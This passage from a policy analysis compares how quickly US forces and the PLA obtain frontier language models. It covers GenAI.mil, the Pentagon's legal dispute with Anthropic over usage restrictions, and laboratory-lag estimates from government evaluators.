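OpenAI's model took months to reach GenAI.mil even though the company was willing to supply it. OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract since June 2025, and in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) it promised to support "all lawful uses". Of the four contractors, only Anthropic was kept off the platform by a disagreement over terms, and Claude never joined. Legal compulsion, which Washington fears Beijing can use, would not have shortened OpenAI's wait, because someone would still have had to build and test a secure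 system.

### Classified networks

Officials also promised to put the models on classified networks quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters in December 2025 that deployment at different classification levels would start in the coming "days and weeks", according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025). The January memo described GenAI.mil as a way to reach personnel "at all classification levels". But at the end of August, the Pentagon was still announcing approvals for Impact Level 5, which does not cover classified information.

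Classified work runs on other systems, with different suppliers and security levels. The best known is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and helping commanders choose targets. Michael has said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" for this kind of work, meaning Claude. By late May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which has merged with xAI) and several other companies to make models available on classified networks. The agreements do not show that anyone was using the models yet.

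Better evidence came on 10 September, when Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael was defending his side of a dispute, so his account of users' preferences deserves some caution, but he would have little reason to lie about whether they had the models.

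OpenAI's and xAI's models had therefore reached classified users by early September. If Maven's users moved straight from Claude to these models, they probably had them by July. Intelligence staff would then have been using ChatGPT on secret material weeks before clerks could use it for routine paperwork such as travel forms. That would reverse the usual order, in which an army tries new software on routine work first. The reason may be that the Pentagon moves much faster when it has to replace a system that people already depend on.

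Michael did not mention anyone using Gemini on Maven, and Google's agreement that spring does not establish when its models were first used. The Pentagon has not published when any of the three companies' models first ran on a classified network, or which versions they were. The delay before models reach classified work, where speed would matter most in a war, is therefore unknown.

### Two million users

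The number of users has grown fast. Michael said that only 80,000 personnel were using AI in December 2025 and that 1.5 million were using GenAI.mil by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The 80,000 figure must predate GenAI.mil's launch, because Dahut counted 500,000 users within a week of the launch and a million within a month. By the end of August the Department of War had recorded more than 1.7 million unique users, over half of its workforce.

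In late September a senior official reported that GenAI.mil had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure. Even if every earlier user came back that week, at least 300,000 people would have had to try the platform for the first time in less than four weeks. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok might have brought a rush of new users, or the two figures may count different things.

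These totals are also weak evidence of how much work the models do. A unique user may have typed one question in December and never returned. Fortune (2026) judged in June that the quality of the resulting work was still unproven. Kliger's team offered examples of success, including a laboratory director who drafted contract documents in hours instead of weeks and a user at Navy Recruiting Command who built a personnel database in three months. The team said the database would otherwise have taken several years. Officials chose these cases, and nobody has published a comparison of staff who use the platform with staff who don't.

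Early users gave more mixed accounts. An infantry corporal won praise for using Gemini to write operating procedures for a company. A reservist got usable training plans, but they lacked the Army's terminology. One defence official said colleagues were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, an older military chatbot that the Pentagon was shutting down. The same official was alarmed that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default, since most users had no training and would not know to look for the setting to turn this off.

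The sharpest complaint dates from September 2026, after ChatGPT and Grok became available on GenAI.mil. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no programming interface, so the official could not connect a model to other software, use one inside an email inbox, or build agents.

The last point seems to contradict the Pentagon, which reported that users had built more than 100,000 agents by April and hundreds of thousands by June. They used Agent Designer, a Google tool on the platform that creates an agent from a description in ordinary language. Both accounts are probably right. An agent inside GenAI.mil can sort the documents it is given, but without a programming interface it can't easily act in the systems where the official works. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate,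 and the work done at home presumably did not involve sensitive files, but even a threefold difference would be a large loss.

The thirty-day target measures when a model arrives, not what the surrounding product can do. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and customised assistants, and the Pentagon promised more features later. The Pentagon could install every new model within thirty days and still leave its staff well behind commercial customers who use the same model with full access to email and code.

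GenAI.mil is also mainly for office work. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the platform's models in combat, and OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much computing power and too good a connection for that. The dates in the table therefore describe access for planning, logistics and administration. A drone operator or a ship's crew may wait longer or use different models.

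There has been no public sign since September that the Pentagon has added a programming interface or GPT-5.6 Terra to GenAI.mil.

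## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: what happens when a laboratory refuses

OpenAI's models reached GenAI.mil late because securing and testing them took months. Claude never reached it because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on what the military would be allowed to do with it. Their dispute has a fuller public record than any other between a frontier laboratory and its own country's armed forces, and the court files give dates for most of the steps.

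### A supplier in good standing

The US military began using Claude in 2024 in connection with various operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed, and most of the facts it sets out were undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That June, the government authorised Claude for Impact Level 5, which GenAI.mil requires.

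Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users typed and had no technical means of enforcing them.

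The Pentagon accepted the two exclusions until autumn 2025, when it and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. Officials then asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, in the memo that set the thirty-day target, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

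On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said he would otherwise label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

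### The two sides' reasons

The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, a government lawyer called Anthropic's terms an "operational veto" and warned that the company might build limits into the software without telling anyone. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

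Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

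Anthropic gave a different reason for each exclusion. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

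Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. They fought in court over whether it could also treat the refusal itself as a threat to national security. Even the America First Policy Institute, which defended the designation, agreed that a company may decline the government's business. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objected to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses.

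### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 supply chain act go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Its challenge under the older law, Section 3252, went to Lin in California.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
|---|---|---|
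| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the measures | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat. Michael had also written the risk assessment himself while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

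The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 act without any bad motive. Anthropic had said that it could not turn Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

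Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the act covered deception and subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision lets the government treat ordinary licence terms as a security risk.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on free speech. The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On free speech, Lin concluded that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, while the appeals judges attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

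Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

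The litigation probably had little effect on which models soldiers got or when. Lin's injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and neither court considered requiring the Pentagon to keep Claude.

### What the break cost

On 10 September, 28 weeks after Trump's order, Michael estimated that 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude. According to Vincent, he expected the rest to move by the end of the month, so the whole change would take about seven months. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer had allowed 180 days, so the work overran slightly.

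US forces had a model throughout the seven months, because Claude stayed on classified systems while engineers installed and tested its replacements. Anthropic had no means of switching it off. If the Pentagon added no newer versions of Claude after the break, which seems likely, the last users to move had a model at least six months old by September. Hegseth's January memo had called for an end to the use of such outdated models.

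Office staff may have lost more. Claude already had Impact Level 5 authorisation when talks about GenAI.mil began in autumn 2025, and ChatGPT did not reach the platform until the end of August 2026. If the parties had agreed on terms, Claude could plausibly have been available there months earlier than ChatGPT, although it would still have needed some testing on the platform.

The Pentagon also benefited from the break, because it now has several suppliers and the next refusal should delay it less. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier. But the Pentagon could have added suppliers without removing Claude.

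### The NSA and Mythos

One part of the Department of War seems to have kept working with Anthropic. On 7 April, five weeks after the designations, the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. News reports in Lin's record indicate that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, began deploying it at about that time, as did NASA.

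In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Later that month, parts of the agency lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits, which suggests that other parts kept it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). On 18 August, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. That claim deserves less weight because it comes from a Russian security news site and concerns a secret American operation. All of these reports predate the 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products, so they do not show whether the NSA still has Mythos.

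If at least the April and June reports are right, the NSA had an Anthropic model that the public could not get, and Anthropic's engineers were there to help. Critics of military-civil fusion fear this kind of access in China, where the closest known parallel is the Cyberspace Force's reported visits to Zhipu. The NSA got this access, apparently by agreement, from a company that its own department had blacklisted. Anthropic had never objected to foreign intelligence or offensive cyber work, so the two exclusions did not prevent this.

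### What Washington can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them first. Wilfully refusing is a crime. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but then chose the supply chain designations, and there is no public sign that the government ever invoked it. Lin noted that the two threats were contradictory, because using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designations meant treating it as a danger.

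It is unclear whether the act would have worked. It was designed for goods such as steel and aircraft parts, and Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that a limit on military operations is not an ordinary term of sale. No court has decided this question for an AI model.

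Compelling Anthropic would also have given the Pentagon only part of what it needed. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude, but it lacked permission for two uses and a reliable supply of future versions. An order could have supplied the permission, but engineers working under duress would have built the next version. The Pentagon's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a new model even if it accepted the contract. If the government believed this, it had little reason to force the company to build one.

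Punishing Anthropic was easier. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the ban, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Lin's injunction contained much of this damage within weeks.

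The threat may matter more to other laboratories. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking a designation. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That was too soon for the punishment to have prompted the talks, though the punishment may have affected how they ended. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). So the United States has a strong way to discourage laboratories from refusing, even if its power to override a refusal is doubtful.

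### Could a Chinese laboratory refuse?

No Chinese laboratory is known to have publicly turned down a request from the PLA, but at least two have prohibited military use in their licences. DeepSeek's licence for its early models, including the first release of V3 in December 2024, ruled out military use "in any way". Zhipu's licences for ChatGLM-6B, a small model from 2023, and GLM-4-9B, released in June 2024, also barred military use.

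Neither ban lasted. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how a model is used, and moved V3 to the same licence in March 2025. Zhipu adopted the MIT licence for its main models that year. The most likely reason is commercial, because developers prefer a standard licence that their lawyers already know. There is no evidence that the PLA asked for the change.

The bans don't seem to have held the PLA back while they were in force. To use GLM-4-9B, the unit behind the October 2024 tender would have had to get a waiver from Zhipu or ignore the licence. The artillery academy's researchers who assessed V3 may have broken DeepSeek's terms, depending on which release they used. Neither company is known to have complained, although Meta did about Llama. Unitree's pledge not to weaponise its robots doesn't seem to have held the PLA back either.

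A Chinese laboratory can probably refuse quietly, by asking too high a price or saying that its engineers are busy, and outsiders would never know. Refusing publicly, as Amodei did when he said Anthropic could not in good conscience agree, would be much more dangerous. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the share offering of Ant Group, which he controlled and which was about to make the largest offering in history. The authorities gave regulatory reasons, but few other executives have since tried anything similar. Refusing to help the army would touch a more sensitive subject than financial regulation.

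On Lin's account, Washington also punished a company for criticising it in public. But Anthropic could turn to an independent court, which a Chinese laboratory would not have. The company sued six days after the formal designation and won an injunction 17 days later.

Refusal would also achieve less in China as long as laboratories there publish their best models. The Pentagon had to negotiate with Anthropic because only the company can supply new versions of Claude, whereas the PLA could keep using DeepSeek's published models even if its founder refused to work with the military.

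## The delays in China and the United States compared

Most of the dates so far show how long a military waits for a model after a laboratory releases it. A comparison of the PLA with US forces must also include the laboratory lag, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

### Seven months, more or less

In January 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. This average is the usual figure for the lag between the two countries' laboratories. It is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

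The average is more reliable than any single comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145 on the index, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 140 to 153. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so that 13-point range equals almost a year of progress.

A later Epoch AI figure, from May 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones instead of China with the United States. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This comparison may be more useful for the PLA, which relies mostly on open-weight models. The average gap was 8 points, which would be seven months at 14 points a year. The two measures can disagree because progress comes in jumps. A big American release immediately widens the gap in points, but the lag in months is counted from the release of the first closed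 model that matched the open one.

The US government's testing centre has made its own estimates. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5 from August 2025. It used a method that psychologists developed for marking exams, with AI models as the students and tasks as the questions. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, such that the model's chance of solving the task is

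p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

Zhipu did better two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

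### Why the lag depends on the skill

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, compared with eight months in CAISI's evaluation. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that are not public. Training on public tests, by accident or on purpose, can make a model look better than it is.

Differences between models are also harder to see on easy tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. The small percentages reported in the press are therefore a poor measure of delay. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and China Daily's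 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at around 3%. A gap of that size can take weeks or most of a year to close, depending on how hard the test is.

The lag is shorter in cyber work, which matters a great deal to an army. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it on short tasks that test a single hacking skill. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI can't tell whether models get stuck because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

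| Chinese model | Skill | Comparable American model | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
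| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long network attack | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months | AISI |

In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Its main example is the Zhipu model that matched the five-month-older Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools. That model was almost certainly GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. This lag fits AISI's results for short tasks. The committee is probably right about cyber work, but a fall from six months to four or five is a smaller change than its wording suggests.

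A laboratory can apparently catch up a long way in one skill within a few months. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of building such tools, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes all its gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Some analysts think the general lag has nearly gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had toppled the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. On the ranking the article cites, K3 beat GPT-5.5, released in April, which would make the lag less than three months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator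 scaling01 (2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Government testers found that K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running its own code on the target, in 41 tasks. The best American models did so in 20 on average. K3 may well be closer to the frontier in other work, but these results are a reason not to assume that the lag is short everywhere.

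The lag could also grow again. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Distillation helps Chinese laboratories make up for spending less. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, argues that it may explain why they consistently stay a few months behind, since they can only distill a model that already exists. But a range of four to fourteen months isn't very consistent, and laboratories that learned only from published research would also tend to follow the leader.

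### The cases side by side

| Army and model | Release | First military request | First documented use | Channel | Was fusion needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA: GLM-4 | January 2024, small open version in June | October 2024 | | Tender | Not shown |
| PLA: DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | February 2025 | March 2025, in a hospital | Published weights | No |
| PLA: Qwen-32B | | May 2025 | | Published weights | No |
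| PLA: DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | May 2026, version not stated | | Published weights | No |
| PLA: Kimi and MiniMax | | May 2026 | | Published weights | No |
| PLA: Meta's Llama | February 2023 | | June 2024, in research | Leaked or published weights | No |
| PLA: GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | | 2025, in research | Distillation | No |
| US: Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Contract of July 2025 | April 2026 | Contract | Does not apply |
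| US: GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Contract of June 2025 | August 2026 | Contract | Does not apply |
| US: Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected users | | About April 2026, at the NSA | Agreement | Does not apply |

For the PLA, the column for documented use has the fewest entries. The Pentagon, by contrast, signed contracts with the laboratories and then waited for whatever models they released next.

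In nearly all of the Chinese cases, the PLA had access because the model was public. It could have downloaded every Chinese model in the table, except possibly GLM-4. In both countries, companies other than the developer often do the final work of getting a model into military use. PLA units hire integrators, and the Pentagon first used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Secure networks also slow adoption in both militaries.

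US forces depend on closed models and the PLA mostly doesn't, so a laboratory's refusal delays US forces more. Ownership seems to matter much less, since none of the known requests from 2026 is for GLM, even though local governments own a stake in its developer, Zhipu.

### Working the sum

If Chinese laboratories trail American ones by seven months and the PLA first requests a model two months after its release, the PLA is nine months behind the American frontier when it makes the request, and further behind when it starts using the model. Two months is a generous assumption. DeepSeek appeared in the procurement records about that soon after its release, but the request for GLM came four or nine months after release, depending on the version.

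If the Pentagon meets its thirty-day target, US forces are one month behind the frontier and at least eight months ahead of the PLA. The two militaries would be equally far behind if the American delay were nine months. Among the models on GenAI.mil with known dates, GPT-5.4 had the longest delay, at almost six months.

| Assumption | Laboratory lag | Chinese military lag | American military lag | US lead |
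|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 months | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Pentagon as fast as with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Pentagon as slow as with GPT-5.4 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Short laboratory lag, as in cyber work | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Longer laboratory lag, as for V4 Pro | 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| PLA installs the model on release day | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| PLA orders a purpose-built system | 7 | 7.5 | 1 | 13.5 |
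| Short laboratory lag and slow Pentagon | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The Chinese military lag has the widest range in the table, but most of that range would delay the PLA further. A longer American lag reduces the US lead the most. Raising it from one month to six cuts the lead by five months, compared with three months for the shorter laboratory lag and two for instant installation by the PLA.

In the last row the two armies are level, and a PLA unit that installed the model on release day would be two months ahead. But this row combines a laboratory lag from cyber work with the wait for an office chatbot. For cyber work, the NSA apparently had Mythos Preview at about the time Anthropic announced it. With no American delay and a four-month laboratory lag, the United States would be four months ahead of even a PLA unit that installed its model on release day.

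The wait for GPT-5.4 also exaggerates the American delay, because a military needs only one good supplier to get leading models quickly. GenAI.mil's users already had Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. The loss of Anthropic sets US forces back only until another American laboratory matches its models, which may not take long. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

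If Fedasiuk is right, the answer becomes much less certain. With Chinese laboratories one month behind American ones and the People's Liberation Army getting models two months after release, the two militaries would be level if the American delay were three months. The Pentagon's delay was shorter than that for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for Gemini 3.0 Flash or GPT-5.4.

Fusion mainly affects the Chinese military lag, which limits what it can achieve. Even if the PLA got every model on release day, it would still be seven months behind the American frontier and six months behind US forces that met the thirty-day target. To draw level with those forces, it would need each model six months before release. Chinese laboratories rarely have finished models that early. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2. It then held back the weights for two weeks for safety work, according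 to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A PLA unit that got the weights on the day of the announcement would have had them two weeks before everyone else.

### Faster experiments, wider use

In their Foreign Affairs essay, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul make the best case that the PLA experiments faster. The short deadlines in the PLA's tenders support part of this, but they don't show whether suppliers delivered on time.

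Kania, Liao and Arostegui are more sceptical about how well the Chinese system works in practice. They give no dates for language models, but the figures on use are consistent with their scepticism. The Pentagon counted more than two million GenAI.mil users in a single week, whereas the best-documented PLA use is still in hospitals. Some of that difference must come from secrecy, because the PLA has little reason to publish how many of its staff use a chatbot.

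The PLA may well be ahead in the number of small trials, while US forces are ahead in daily use. It is unclear which would matter more in a war. Much of the American use is paperwork, and a PLA unit could benefit more from an older model connected to its own sensors and maps. The tenders show that PLA units want such systems, but there is no public evidence that any unit has one working with a leading language model.
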